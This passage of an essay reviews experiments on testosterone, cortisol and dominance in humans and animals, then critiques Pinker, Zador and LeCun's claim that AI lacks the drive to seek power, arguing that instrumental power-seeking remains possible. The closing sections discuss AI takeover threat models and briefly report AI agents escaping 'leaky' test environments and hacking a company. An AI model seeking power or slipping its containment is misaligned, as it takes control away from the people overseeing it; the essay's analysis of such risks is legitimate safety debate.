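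*Hair testosterone and cortisol interactively predict problematic pornography use* found the predicted interaction in men for problematic pornography use. But testosterone was unrelated to risk taking or impulsivity, whether or not the researchers took cortisol into account, and risk taking is much closer to the original hypothesis than pornography use is. *Day-to-day associations between testosterone, sexual desire and courtship efforts in young men* found no interaction for how much effort men put into courtship. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, the large 2025 trial discussed in the next section, found no interaction in the predicted direction.

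### Does the effect depend on the setting?

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the average effect may be close to zero because the effect is strong in some settings and reversed in others. In a context-dependent version of the hypothesis, Knight and colleagues propose that testosterone increases concern with status in general. With low cortisol, a man tries to gain status, so he prefers to challenge opponents who rank above him. With high cortisol, he tries not to lose status, so he avoids strong opponents and competes against weak ones.

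They tested this by giving 115 men testosterone or a placebo before a maths competition against men and women. In the early rounds, low-cortisol men given testosterone leaned towards competing against men, who are stereotyped as better at maths, while high-cortisol men leaned towards competing against women. Once the players had learned who beat whom, their choices depended on the opponent's record and no longer on gender. Low-cortisol men on testosterone now preferred higher-status opponents, and high-cortisol men preferred lower-status ones.

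This is the most interesting of the defenders' results, because the theory predicts which opponent each kind of man should choose, and because each man made several decisions. But the analysis divides 115 men by treatment, cortisol and type of opponent, and the relevant status cue changed partway through. The result needs to be replicated with the cue, the cortisol measure and the analysis fixed beforehand. Both Dekkers and colleagues and Grebe and colleagues have called for large preregistered studies of the hypothesis.

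Defenders also disagree about which hormone levels to measure. Vongas and colleagues criticize Grebe's group for using baseline levels and ignoring changes during a contest. Knight and colleagues argue that baseline cortisol is usually the right measure, because cortisol's effects on the reproductive system build up slowly, but that short-term changes matter more after a sudden stress. Both positions are reasonable, but the hypothesis is very hard to refute if its defenders can switch between them after a null result.

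Sex differences do not explain much either. Measurement problems could explain a weaker effect in women, but in Grebe and colleagues' seven samples, the average interaction for the traits closest to the hypothesis was 0.06 in men, opposite to the predicted direction, and −0.03 in women.

The experiment by Knight and colleagues also leaves cortisol's role uncertain. They assigned testosterone at random but could only measure the cortisol each man arrived with. Men with high cortisol may also have been more anxious, slept worse or had a harder month, and any of these could have changed how they responded to the dose. Assigning both hormones at random would address this problem, but Knight and colleagues write that nobody has yet validated a method for manipulating the two together.

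## Experiments that give people testosterone

In an administration study, researchers randomly assign participants to receive testosterone or a placebo. If the two groups then behave differently, age, temperament or recent quarrels cannot explain the difference, though they might explain a correlation between hormones and behaviour. Allee injected hens with testosterone to see whether it would raise their rank. The human experiments similarly test whether a dose makes people more aggressive, more competitive or more concerned with status.

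### Drops, gels and injections

Until about 2009, researchers gave single doses of testosterone almost only to women. The usual dose was half a milligram under the tongue, about four hours before the task. In *Prejudice and truth about the effect of testosterone on human bargaining behaviour* (2010), Eisenegger, Naef and colleagues recruited only women because researchers knew the right dose and delay for women but not for men.

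This is a large dose for a woman. According to the 2020 meta-analysis by Geniole and colleagues, it raises her testosterone to about twenty times its usual level, whereas recent single doses for men raise theirs by 50% to 100%. There is also little evidence for the four-hour delay. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* traces it to an experiment by Tuiten and colleagues that tested eight women and had a p value of 0.04. The women's testosterone had returned to baseline by the time the effect appeared.

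Men usually receive testosterone as a gel on the shoulders and upper arms or back. The protocol in *Exogenous Testosterone Increases Decoy Effect in Healthy Males* uses 150 milligrams and allows three hours for it to work, but other researchers have waited four or 16 hours. Injections can raise testosterone much further. The newest method is a gel inside the nostrils, with a total dose of 11 milligrams. In *Using a Psychopharmacogenetic Approach To Identify the Pathways*, Geniole, Procyshyn and colleagues (2019) tested it on 13 men, who received testosterone on one day and a placebo on another. Testosterone rose sharply within 15 minutes and was still above the placebo level after three hours. The nasal gel comes closest of these methods to a natural pulse, because the rise is quick and stays within the range of healthy men.

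Most of these studies are double-blind, so neither the participants nor the staff who meet them know who received what. Blinding is especially important with testosterone because people have strong beliefs about it. Researchers have to tell participants that they may receive the hormone, and a man who thinks he has received it may act the way he expects testosterone to make him act. In the 2019 nasal-gel study, men's guesses about their treatment were no better than chance.

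### Contradictory results from the ultimatum game

Two of the best-known experiments used the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. They appeared in the same month and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game*, Zak, Kurzban and colleagues (2009) gave 25 men a skin gel with testosterone on one occasion and a placebo on another, and had them play the game 16 hours after each. The men offered an average of $4.63 out of $10 on testosterone and $5.08 on the placebo. The researchers defined generosity as a man's offer minus the lowest offer he would accept himself. By this measure, testosterone made men 27% less generous, and they concluded that it causes men to behave antisocially.

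Inoue and colleagues later used the same subtraction in their study of rugby players but called the result acquiescence. By their definition, Zak's men had become less submissive rather than less generous. The statistical evidence was also weak. Of the 48 men recruited, only 25 finished. The p value for generosity was 0.035 in a test for an effect in one direction, and would have been 0.07 in a test for an effect in either direction. A second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between the men, gave 0.048.

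Eisenegger and colleagues had 60 women offer another player 0, 2, 3 or 5 francs out of 10, which the recipient could reject. Women given testosterone offered 3.90 francs on average, and those given a placebo offered 3.40. The researchers attributed the difference to a concern for status, because having an offer rejected is a snub and a fair offer avoids it. Women who responded to offers could do nothing to avoid a snub, so the status hypothesis predicted that testosterone would not affect how often they rejected offers, and it did not.

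However, Burnham's finding that men with more testosterone reject low offers also seemed to support the status hypothesis. Rejection rates cannot be used to test the hypothesis if it can predict both an increase and no change.

The women's beliefs about their treatment had at least as large an effect as the treatment. Women who thought they had received testosterone offered 0.92 francs less than women who thought they had not, while the hormone itself raised offers by 0.64 francs in the same analysis. The researchers asked about these beliefs after the game, so a woman who had just made a mean offer may have blamed it on testosterone. Eisenegger and colleagues checked for this and found that the women who believed they had received testosterone were no more aggressive, dominant or manipulative than the others. This does not rule out the explanation, because a woman who is not usually selfish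 could still look for an excuse for one mean offer.

In *Testosterone causes both prosocial and antisocial status-enhancing behaviors in human males*, Dreher and colleagues (2016) changed the game to separate aggression from status-seeking. Forty men received an injection of testosterone or a placebo. They then responded to offers, after which they could pay to punish or reward the proposer. Men on testosterone punished proposers more often, and higher testosterone was associated with more punishment of unfair offers in particular. They were also more likely to reward large offers and gave bigger rewards, which a simple link between testosterone and aggression cannot explain.

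This is a better test of the status hypothesis than the ordinary game because it allows both hostile and generous behaviour. But it had only about 20 men in each group, and the 250-milligram injection tripled blood testosterone, a far larger rise than most contests cause. The later large trials did not let players punish or reward a proposer in this way, so this result remains unconfirmed.

### Wanting status and wanting power

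Economic games are a poor way to study status because it is often unclear which choice would earn a player status. *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* (Nave, Nadler and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two experiments. Testosterone increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other, and both teams explained their result as status-seeking.

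Nave and colleagues studied whether testosterone increases men's preference for status. They gave 125 men 100 milligrams of testosterone in skin gel and 118 men a placebo, and tested them four hours later. The men compared five pairs of clothing brands, such as Calvin Klein and Levi's, that differed more in prestige than in perceived quality. Men on testosterone preferred the prestigious brands slightly more than men on placebo did, by 0.18 standard deviations (p = 0.04).

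In a second task, the men read advertisements for six products, each described as high in quality, as a source of status, or as a source of power. Nave and colleagues defined status as respect and admiration from others, and power as control over valued resources. Testosterone increased the men's liking for products described as sources of status by about 0.28 standard deviations (p = 0.02), but had practically no effect on their liking for products described as sources of power (−0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.21).

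Because it separates status from power, this is one of the few human experiments that bear on whether testosterone creates a wish for power. The results gave no sign of this, but liking an advertisement for a product is very different from wanting control over other people. The positive result for status is also fragile. Both p values are close to the usual limit of 0.05, the men bought nothing, and the effect on what they said they would buy or pay was weaker and not significant.

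### Aggression in some men only

Researchers cannot let participants hit each other, so many measure aggression with the point-subtraction aggression task. A man earns a point, worth 50 cents in the 2019 study, by pressing a key 100 times. He believes that an opponent in another room keeps stealing his points, but the opponent does not exist and the computer takes them. Pressing a second key ten times protects his points for a while, and pressing a third key ten times takes a point from the opponent. He cannot keep the points he takes, so he gains nothing by harming the opponent. Researchers count how often he presses the stealing key for each point he loses.

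The task has some validity as a measure of retaliation, since violent offenders steal more in it, on average, than other people do. It does not measure dominance, because the opponent never yields and the players have no rank to gain.

In 2017 Justin Carré and colleagues gave 114 men either a skin gel containing 150 milligrams of testosterone or a placebo before this task. Testosterone did not significantly increase stealing overall (p = 0.11), but it did increase stealing among men who described themselves as dominant or low in self-control.

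Geniole, Procyshyn and colleagues followed this up with the nasal gel in 308 men, 154 in each group. They combined three traits into one risk score: high dominance, low self-control and a tendency to see oneself as independent of others. Across all the men, the effect of testosterone was 0.22 standard deviations and just missed significance (p = 0.06). It was 0.27 in men with high risk scores and close to zero in men with low scores.

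They also examined the gene for the androgen receptor, which contains a short sequence that repeats more often in some people than in others. Fewer repeats make the receptor more efficient. Among men with high risk scores and few repeats, testosterone raised aggression by 0.51 standard deviations, but it had no detectable effect in high-scoring men with many repeats. If this is right, testosterone works through the androgen receptor in people, as it seems to in California mice after a fight.

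Men with high scores and few repeats also reported more pleasure from stealing points when they had received testosterone, but no more anger at losing them. This suggests a link with reward, which would be another similarity to the mice. But the researchers measured pleasure with a single question after the game, and men who had stolen a lot may have said they enjoyed it because they had done it.

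These results are the best experimental evidence that testosterone makes some men more aggressive, but they are weaker than they look. The researchers chose two of the three traits because those traits had mattered in Carré's 114 men, so applying the risk score to the same men did not really test it. In the new sample, the difference between high-risk and low-risk men was barely significant (p = 0.043), and the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance or corrected for the number of tests. Geniole and Carré themselves wrote in 2020 that such findings needed independent replication in large samples.

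### The average effect on aggression

A 2020 meta-analysis by Geniole and colleagues pooled just over a dozen experiments in which researchers gave people testosterone and measured aggression. The average effect was r = 0.046 (95% confidence interval −0.015 to 0.108), equivalent to a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The estimate was 0.055 in men and 0.012 in women, though only two results came from women.

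In men, the correlation between natural short-term changes in testosterone and aggression was 0.162, about three times as strong as the effect of giving the hormone. We would expect this gap if provocation raised both testosterone and aggression, or if aggression raised testosterone. However, the two estimates are uncertain enough that the true values could be the same, and a laboratory dose may not have all the effects of a natural rise.

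*Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males* (Chegeni, Pallesen and colleagues, 2021) pooled 12 randomized trials with 562 men. Anabolic-androgenic steroids are testosterone and synthetic drugs based on it, which some athletes take in large amounts to build muscle. After the researchers excluded one outlier, steroids raised self-reported aggression by 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.31). The excluded trial of 27 men had found more irritability and anger on the placebo, so leaving it out raised the average.

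Ratings by observers showed no increase in aggression, and neither did an analysis limited to higher doses. If steroids made men more aggressive, one would expect other people to notice and larger doses to have larger effects. Chegeni and colleagues also rated every trial as having a high risk of bias because none had tested whether the blinding worked. Men who guessed that they were taking steroids may have described themselves as more aggressive because they expected to be.

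### How many people an experiment needs

With n people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, if

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

With 20 people per group, √(2/20) is 0.316 and d is 0.89, which would put about 81% of the people on testosterone above the average person on the placebo. With 500 per group, d falls to 0.18, which would put only 57% above that average.

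| People per group | Experiment | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 | Dreher and colleagues, punishment and reward | 0.89 |
| 30 | Eisenegger and colleagues, offers | 0.72 |
| 57 | Carré's study of aggression | 0.52 |
| 154 | Geniole, Procyshyn and colleagues, aggression | 0.32 |
| 500 | *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* | 0.18 |

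Zak's study does not fit in the table because each man served as his own control, which lets an experiment detect smaller effects with the same number of participants.

As in the dual-hormone studies, significant results from small experiments exaggerate small effects. With 20 people per group, the observed difference has to be at least 0.64 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true difference is 0.18, the experiment has about a 9% chance of reaching significance, and any significant result will exaggerate the effect's size more than threefold and may even point in the wrong direction. Several such experiments, each with many possible outcomes, could easily give the contradictory results seen in the ultimatum game.

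Researchers need even more people to show that testosterone affects some men and not others. If they split a sample in half and compare testosterone's effect in each half, they need about four times as many people to detect a difference between the two effects as to detect an overall effect of the same size. With 154 men per group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.64 standard deviations or more between the halves. A continuous risk score uses the data more efficiently than a split does, but the result in those 308 men is still uncertain.

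### Larger experiments on competition and risk

Nadler, Wibral and colleagues (2024), in *Does a single dose of testosterone increase willingness to compete*, reported two experiments that separate teams had designed independently, one in Europe and one in the United States. One had 91 men and the other 242, and between them they measured behaviour four hours and 21 to 24 hours after a single dose. Both examined willingness to compete, confidence and risk-taking, and neither found an effect distinguishable from zero.

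By the formula above, the two experiments could reliably detect differences of about 0.6 and 0.36. They are therefore evidence against large effects, but Nadler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting small ones would require very large samples.

*Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, by Anna Dreber and colleagues, reported on such a sample a year later. 1,000 men aged 18 to 45 took part at three sites in Ontario between 2018 and 2023. Half received the 11-milligram nasal gel, which raises testosterone in the blood by 60% to 80%, and half a placebo. They began the tasks half an hour later. Carré, whose own work had suggested that testosterone makes some men more aggressive, helped lead the trial.

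The researchers specified nine main tests after the trial began but before looking at the data. To reduce the risk of false positives, they counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.005. With that threshold, the trial could reliably detect a difference of 0.23.

Besides the ultimatum game, the men played a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the second player decides how much to return. In the dictator game, a man decides how much of $10 to give away. In a charity game, the men divided money between themselves and a food bank, and the researchers varied how much the food bank received for each dollar donated. If testosterone makes men seek status, and costly gifts earn more status, men on testosterone should be less deterred when giving becomes more expensive.

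To measure competitiveness, the researchers had the men add two-digit numbers for two minutes. Each man could choose either 50 cents for each correct answer, or 75 cents if he beat an anonymous opponent and nothing if he lost.

| Outcome | Predicted effect of testosterone | Difference from placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: offer out of $10 | Higher | $0.06 | −$0.09 to $0.19 |
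| Ultimatum game: unfair offers rejected | More | 1.5 percentage points | −2.6 to 5.6 |
| Trust game: amount sent out of $10 | Lower | $0.08 | −$0.24 to $0.39 |
| Trust game: share returned | Higher | 0.4 percentage points | −1.5 to 2.2 |
| Dictator game: amount given out of $10 | Lower | −$0.04 | −$0.30 to $0.22 |
| Men who chose to compete | More | 1.9 percentage points | −4.1 to 7.9 |
| Risk score (higher means more willing to take risks) | Higher | 0.019 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
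| Loss-aversion score | Lower | 0.032 | −0.096 to 0.159 |
| Charity game: change in percentage donated as the price rises | Less negative | −1.9 | −6.9 to 3.1 |

None of the nine differences was significant, even at the usual 5% level. The smallest p value was 0.21.

The offers in the ultimatum game are particularly informative because the men chose from the same four amounts as the women in Eisenegger's study. Testosterone had raised the women's average offer by 0.50 out of 10, and in Zak's study it had lowered men's offers by $0.45. Both figures lie far outside the new confidence interval. Testosterone still had no detectable effect after adjusting for what the men believed they had received. Men who thought they had received testosterone made slightly lower offers, but this association was only about a fifth as large as in the women.

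The trial did not copy any earlier experiment exactly, so it cannot show that a particular result was false. Eisenegger's participants were women who received a proportionally far larger dose. Zak's result is harder to defend on these grounds, because his participants were men whose testosterone had risen by about 60%, and the main remaining differences were the method and the 16-hour delay.

For the eight outcomes other than the charity test, Dreber and colleagues found strong evidence against effects larger than about 0.15 to 0.26 standard deviations, depending on the outcome. The result for competition is among the less precise, so the trial would probably have missed an effect that led an extra 5% of men to choose the competition. The researchers also found no evidence that testosterone increased competitiveness among men who described themselves as dominant.

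### Intuition and confidence

The 1,000 men also took a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check an answer that comes to mind easily but is wrong. In a well-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In 2017 Gideon Nave and colleagues reported that testosterone lowered men's scores on this test. Their experiment included 243 men, and the abstract, which MindBlog (2017) reproduces, calls it the largest yet on how a dose of testosterone affects behaviour. Three later experiments by other researchers found weak and inconsistent effects. In *Reflecting on the Evidence* (2020), Nave's group replied that the new results were compatible both with no effect and with their original conclusion.

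Meanwhile, the two sides were working together on a larger test, as part of the 1,000-man trial that had begun in 2018. They published the results in *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?* (Knight, Nave and colleagues, 2026). *Contrary to popular belief, a testosterone boost doesn’t make men overconfident* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the men answered seven reworded questions and earned a dollar for each correct answer. Those on testosterone averaged 3.01 correct answers, and those on the placebo averaged 2.86. The difference was not significant and went in the opposite direction to the 2017 result. The estimated effect of testosterone was an increase of about 13% in the odds of a correct answer, with a confidence interval from a 9% fall to a 40% rise.

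The researchers had also expected testosterone to make men more confident in their answers. Instead, the men who received it guessed that they had answered fewer questions correctly, and the difference was significant. The effect may be real, but Nave told Dolan that others should replicate it before anyone draws strong conclusions.

How a man compares himself with others matters more for a theory of dominance. The participants also guessed how many questions the average man in the study had answered correctly. They thought they had done better than average whether they had taken testosterone or the placebo, and testosterone did not significantly change how much better. So there is little sign that the dose made men feel inferior or superior to their rivals.

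The experiment on status goods also had 243 men and shared several authors with the 2017 study, so the two papers probably describe the same participants. The failure of the 2017 result does not refute the brand result, but it is a reason to repeat the brand test in a larger sample before relying on it.

### Economic choices are not dominance

Most of the outcomes in the 1,000-man trial were economic preferences, such as whether a man would take a gamble, trust a stranger or give to a food bank. These choices don't show how much he cares about having power over other people. Rejecting an unfair offer is closer to a contest, but the players were anonymous and a refusal could not establish who would get his way next time.

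The choice to compete was the trial's closest measure of a motive for rank. But a man might have chosen to compete because he was good at arithmetic and wanted the money, and winning would not give him authority over anyone. The men completed a questionnaire about dominance and prestige before receiving the dose, so it could not show whether testosterone changed how dominant they were.

The trial also did not measure aggression. Its remaining tasks concerned sexual motivation and grip strength, so the null results do not contradict the finding that testosterone increased retaliation in some men. To test that finding properly, researchers would have to give the point-subtraction task to a sample of similar size, with the risk score fixed in advance. If the true average effect on aggression is the 0.09 standard deviations from the meta-analysis, a trial with 500 men per group would have only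 about a 30% chance of detecting it. A reliable test would need about 1,850 men per group.

Smaller studies of aggression still have conflicting results. Wagels, Votinov and colleagues (2018), in *Exogenous Testosterone Enhances the Reactivity to Social Provocation in Males*, reported that testosterone strengthened reactions to provocation in an experiment with 103 men. *Testosterone Administration Related Differences in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game*, a study of men and women, found weak evidence that testosterone reduced direct aggression and made people more willing to accept unfair offers.

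### Longer exposure, other doses and women

A single dose imitates a pulse, so it may miss effects that take weeks to build up. Researchers have also given men injections for several months. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Nave as saying that long-term experiments with testosterone are neither safe nor practical, which is true of experiments lasting years. In the trials that Chegeni and colleagues collected, one group received 600 milligrams a week for ten weeks. Their testosterone rose almost fivefold, but they reported no more anger than men on a placebo. Another trial gave men up to 500 milligrams a week for 14 weeks and found no effect on their answers to a questionnaire about assault.

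In a trial by Pope and colleagues, by contrast, men stole more in the point-subtraction task while they were on testosterone. The weekly dose rose in steps to 600 milligrams over six weeks. The men's answers to an aggression questionnaire did not change. Only 27 men completed the task, so the evidence of an effect is weak, but the task measured behavior, while most of the long trials relied on self-reports.

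Another long experiment, *Effects of testosterone enanthate on aggression, risk-taking, competition, mood*, gave men 200 milligrams a week for four weeks while they ate far less than they needed. Testosterone did not affect aggression, risk-taking or competition. However, the researchers chose the sample size to detect changes in muscle rather than behavior. Severe hunger may also suppress interest in rivals, so the result is weak evidence about well-fed men.

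Two findings reduce the concern that the large trial's 30-minute delay was too short. Testosterone often acts by changing gene activity, which can take hours, so an early test might miss some effects. But the paired European and American experiments measured competition and risk-taking hours later, including the next day, and also found no effect, though they were too small to exclude a modest delayed one. A single dose has also changed, within an hour, how men's brains respond to threats, so 30 minutes to an hour is not obviously too soon for testosterone to affect the brain.

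Giving testosterone to adults cannot show how earlier exposure, in the womb or at puberty, affected them. Researchers have tried to estimate exposure before birth from the relative lengths of the index and ring fingers, but the measure is unreliable. Dreber and colleagues cite a study that found no relation between testosterone in umbilical cord blood and economic preferences later in life. Cord blood is a more direct measure than finger length, but it shows only the level at birth.

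The evidence for women is poor because the studies are small and the usual dose is so large. The best long experiment gave 200 postmenopausal women testosterone, estrogen or a placebo for four weeks and found no effect on economic choices, but it had much less statistical power than the 1,000-man trial. A fair comparison of the sexes requires raising testosterone by the same proportion in both, which the usual methods do not do.

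### A dose without a rival

The tasks in these experiments also lack most of the conditions under which testosterone rises naturally. In the 1,000-man trial, the men sat at separate computers and did not learn what they had earned until the end. None of them beat an opponent he knew, and none had a position to defend.

In California mice, the full winner effect required victories as well as testosterone. A similar test in humans would involve giving people testosterone after a real win or loss and observing how they behave in the next contest. The closest result that Geniole and colleagues cite comes from a 2015 experiment by Mehta and colleagues. A single dose of testosterone made women more eager to compete again after a victory, but only if they already scored high in dominance. Even if this result holds up, it suggests only that testosterone strengthens an existing wish to compete.

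## The argument that AI lacks the machinery for wanting power

Despite the weak evidence from experiments on people, some scientists use testosterone to argue that AI systems won't try to take power. They say that certain animals evolved special machinery for wanting to dominate, and that machines designed by engineers have nothing like it.

### What Pinker, Zador and LeCun argue

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the argument before Zador and LeCun did. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that people who fear an AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and holds that the goal has to come from elsewhere. In his view, despots exist because natural selection shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate, and AI might instead develop "along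 female lines", solving problems without any desire to dominate. In an extract from his 2018 book, published by Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he suggests that a designed AI could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

In a Scientific American article, Zador and LeCun compare intelligence with horns, which help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They argue that people connect intelligence with dominance because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain dominance. They point to elephants and orangutans, intelligent animals in which males fight more than females do, and conclude that dominance-seeking is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence".

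LeCun later talked about hardwired drives instead of hormones. In Twitter posts quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he wrote that evolution gave humans drives "for dominance or submission" and that AI assistants would have only drives to submit. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that the desire to dominate "has to be hardwired into an intelligent system". He thought that humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves have it, but orangutans don't, because they are not a social species.

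LeCun also predicts that engineers will design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member", according to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. If he is right about our species, human staff have a drive to dominate but usually follow orders anyway, partly because of pay, contracts and the threat of dismissal. Their obedience doesn't show how something without that drive would behave, which weakens the comparison.

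In August 2025 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like a mother's instincts (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Yann LeCun called this a simplified version of his own plan, which is to build AI that can only pursue the goals people give it, within fixed limits, or guardrails. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* reports that LeCun considered two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy. He described such guardrails as "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives". He also wanted many simpler ones, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives his example of a robot that must not swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

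In 2019, Zador and LeCun thought AI would be safe because nobody had given it a drive to dominate. The 2025 plan instead relies on engineers to give AI a drive to submit, so its safety depends on how well they do that. LeCun had told Fridman that designing guardrails would not be simple and that engineers would have to correct them when systems did something unexpected. He also agreed with critics that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, "are not controllable", but he was confident in a different kind of system that he hoped to build.

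In 2026, LeCun relied less on the claim that AI lacks drives. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he expects scientists to direct AI systems smarter than themselves, much as a professor directs PhD students, and says "we will still be their boss". In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. LeCun replied that the agents were doing what people had asked, and that the test environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

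Later in October, Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, because current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and progress will be gradual (Korean news report, 박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). His point about intelligence is about AI's abilities rather than its motives, so it becomes less reassuring as AI improves.

### Four premises and two conclusions

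Pinker, Zador and LeCun don't set out their argument step by step, but we can state it as four premises:

1. In animals, a specific evolved mechanism produces dominance-seeking.
2. Intelligence alone does not produce it.
3. AI systems have neither the mechanism nor the history of natural selection that built it.
4. Anything that lacks the mechanism lacks the drive.

Even if all four premises are true, they support only the conclusion that AI systems will not want dominance for its own sake. The stronger conclusion, that AI systems will not seek power at all, also requires showing that nobody seeks power without a drive for it. The planner in the opening section had no such drive but still sought power, gathering money only to fund a clinic. The next section covers these instrumental reasons for seeking power.

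Zador and LeCun predict that even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command", but their argument about drives does not support a conclusion that strong.

Pinker argues separately against the idea that an AI might do harm without wanting to dominate. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he considers an AI that floods a town because its only goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because people clever enough to build this AI would not give it control without testing it, and an AI clever enough to be dangerous would not misunderstand its instructions so badly. In his view, the ability to balance conflicting goals is part of intelligence, and he calls a system that pursues one goal and ignores all others "artificially stupid" (quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*).

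This reply conflicts with Pinker's own account of intelligence. If goals come from outside intelligence, a system can be skilled at balancing only the goals it already has. An AI that gives no weight to the town has no conflict to resolve. It may understand that its owners would object, just as a burglar understands that the householder would. Pinker's point about testing is better, but it depends on how careful engineers are and has nothing to do with testosterone or primates. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker mentions an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers of that debate also object that he overlooks instrumental reasons for seeking power.

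### Testosterone or the circuits it acts on

Premise 1 is weakest if the mechanism is supposed to be testosterone. Song sparrows defend territories in autumn without detectable testosterone in their blood, some eunuchs pursued power ruthlessly, and in a study of 1,000 men, a dose of the hormone had no detectable effect on how many chose to compete. In the animal experiments, testosterone mostly changed when, how hard or how long a male competed. Lacking something that adjusts a drive doesn't necessarily mean lacking the drive, so a computer's lack of testosterone is almost no evidence about what it wants.

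A defender can reply that the machinery is made up of neural circuits, and that testosterone is only one of the inputs that adjust them. Pinker's phrase about testosterone-sensitive circuits already allows for this. The experiments on the mouse hypothalamus, including the one with castrated males, are good evidence that such circuits exist.

This reply preserves premise 1, but the correlation with testosterone that Zador and LeCun cite then adds little support, because the circuits can work without the hormone. Also, the known circuits produce attacks, but nobody has shown that they make an animal want rank.

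Some research links rank to a different part of the brain, the prefrontal cortex. In 2017 Hailan Hu's group in China reported on mice that met head-on in a narrow tube, where the lower-ranking mouse usually backs out. When the researchers activated cells in the prefrontal cortex, low-ranking mice pushed harder and won. Mice that won several times this way tended to keep their higher rank afterwards.

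The prefrontal cortex also helps animals plan and make decisions, so animals may win rank partly through general-purpose machinery. This makes it harder to cleanly separate the brain systems behind intelligence from those behind the desire to dominate. It doesn't show that the cortex supplies that desire, though, because the stimulation may only have made the mice more persistent.

### Elephants and orangutans

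Zador and LeCun write that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance. They also write that female orangutans don't seek dominance, while males occasionally fight over females. They reason soundly that intelligence can't easily explain the difference, since males and females of a species are presumably about equally intelligent. But comparing the sexes can't isolate the effect of testosterone, because they differ in other ways too. Adult males of both species are much larger than females, and they can gain more by beating rivals because one male can father young with many females.

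Fieldwork in Sri Lanka supports the claim about female Asian elephants. Female African savanna elephants, however, do form rank orders, in which older females usually outrank younger ones. Researchers who compared the two populations linked the difference to the Sri Lankan elephants having more food and living in looser groups. Females of similar animals can thus differ in how much rank matters to them for reasons with no obvious link to testosterone.

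Male elephants provide the best evidence for Zador and LeCun's view. Adult males periodically enter a state called musth, in which their testosterone rises steeply, they become more aggressive, and they search for females. A male in musth can often drive off a larger male that is not. But male African elephants also have dominance relations outside musth, based largely on age and size. Musth seems to change how hard a male competes, much as the spring rise in testosterone does in birds.

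LeCun's two descriptions of orangutans are hard to reconcile. The 2019 article mentions fights between males, but in 2024 he said the species had no desire to dominate. Large adult males are intolerant of each other and can wound each other badly. Females fight much less, though in one case in Borneo a female and her male companion attacked an older female, who died of her injuries.

LeCun's point that orangutans are not social may still explain why rank matters less to them than to chimpanzees. An animal that spends most of its time alone has few chances to hold rank and little to gain from it. This explanation depends on what rank is worth to the animal, so it would hold whatever hormone was involved.

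The two species that Zador and LeCun chose to illustrate the correlation cannot establish it across animals in general, and other species fit it badly. Female spotted hyenas outrank males that join their clan, although those males have more testosterone. Female bonobos often outrank males too, largely because they support each other in conflicts.

They also remark that people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but this would usually be true even if intelligence helped people gain power. In a group of ten, a leader chosen without regard to intelligence has a 10% chance of being the smartest member. If intelligence tripled that chance, someone other than the smartest member would still lead 70% of the time.

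### Why evolution built a special mechanism

Premise 2 is plausible, since chess programs beat every human player without any sign of wanting to rule over them. But the premise doesn't explain why evolution gave animals a special mechanism for dominance. The answer matters for a capable planner, meaning any system that can predict the results of its actions and choose between them.

Pinker, Zador and LeCun assume that evolution had to build a mechanism for seeking dominance because intelligence alone doesn't create the desire for it. An animal can work out how to gain rank by reasoning, but reasoning can't make it care about rank, so natural selection had to supply the motive. If they are right, an AI won't want dominance for its own sake, however capable it is, unless some process adds that desire. This doesn't settle whether an AI would seek power at all, because it may still find control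 useful for something it does care about.

Another possibility is that the mechanism stores a useful behaviour in animals that can't work out its value. A hen does not know that a higher place in the pecking order will bring her more food next month. But hens that wanted rank may have left more chicks than hens that did not, and passed on the desire without any understanding of its benefits. People's taste for sugar is similar, since a child likes sweets without knowing about calories. The winner effect in crickets also looks like a stored rule, since a cricket can fight for longer after a win without understanding its chances.

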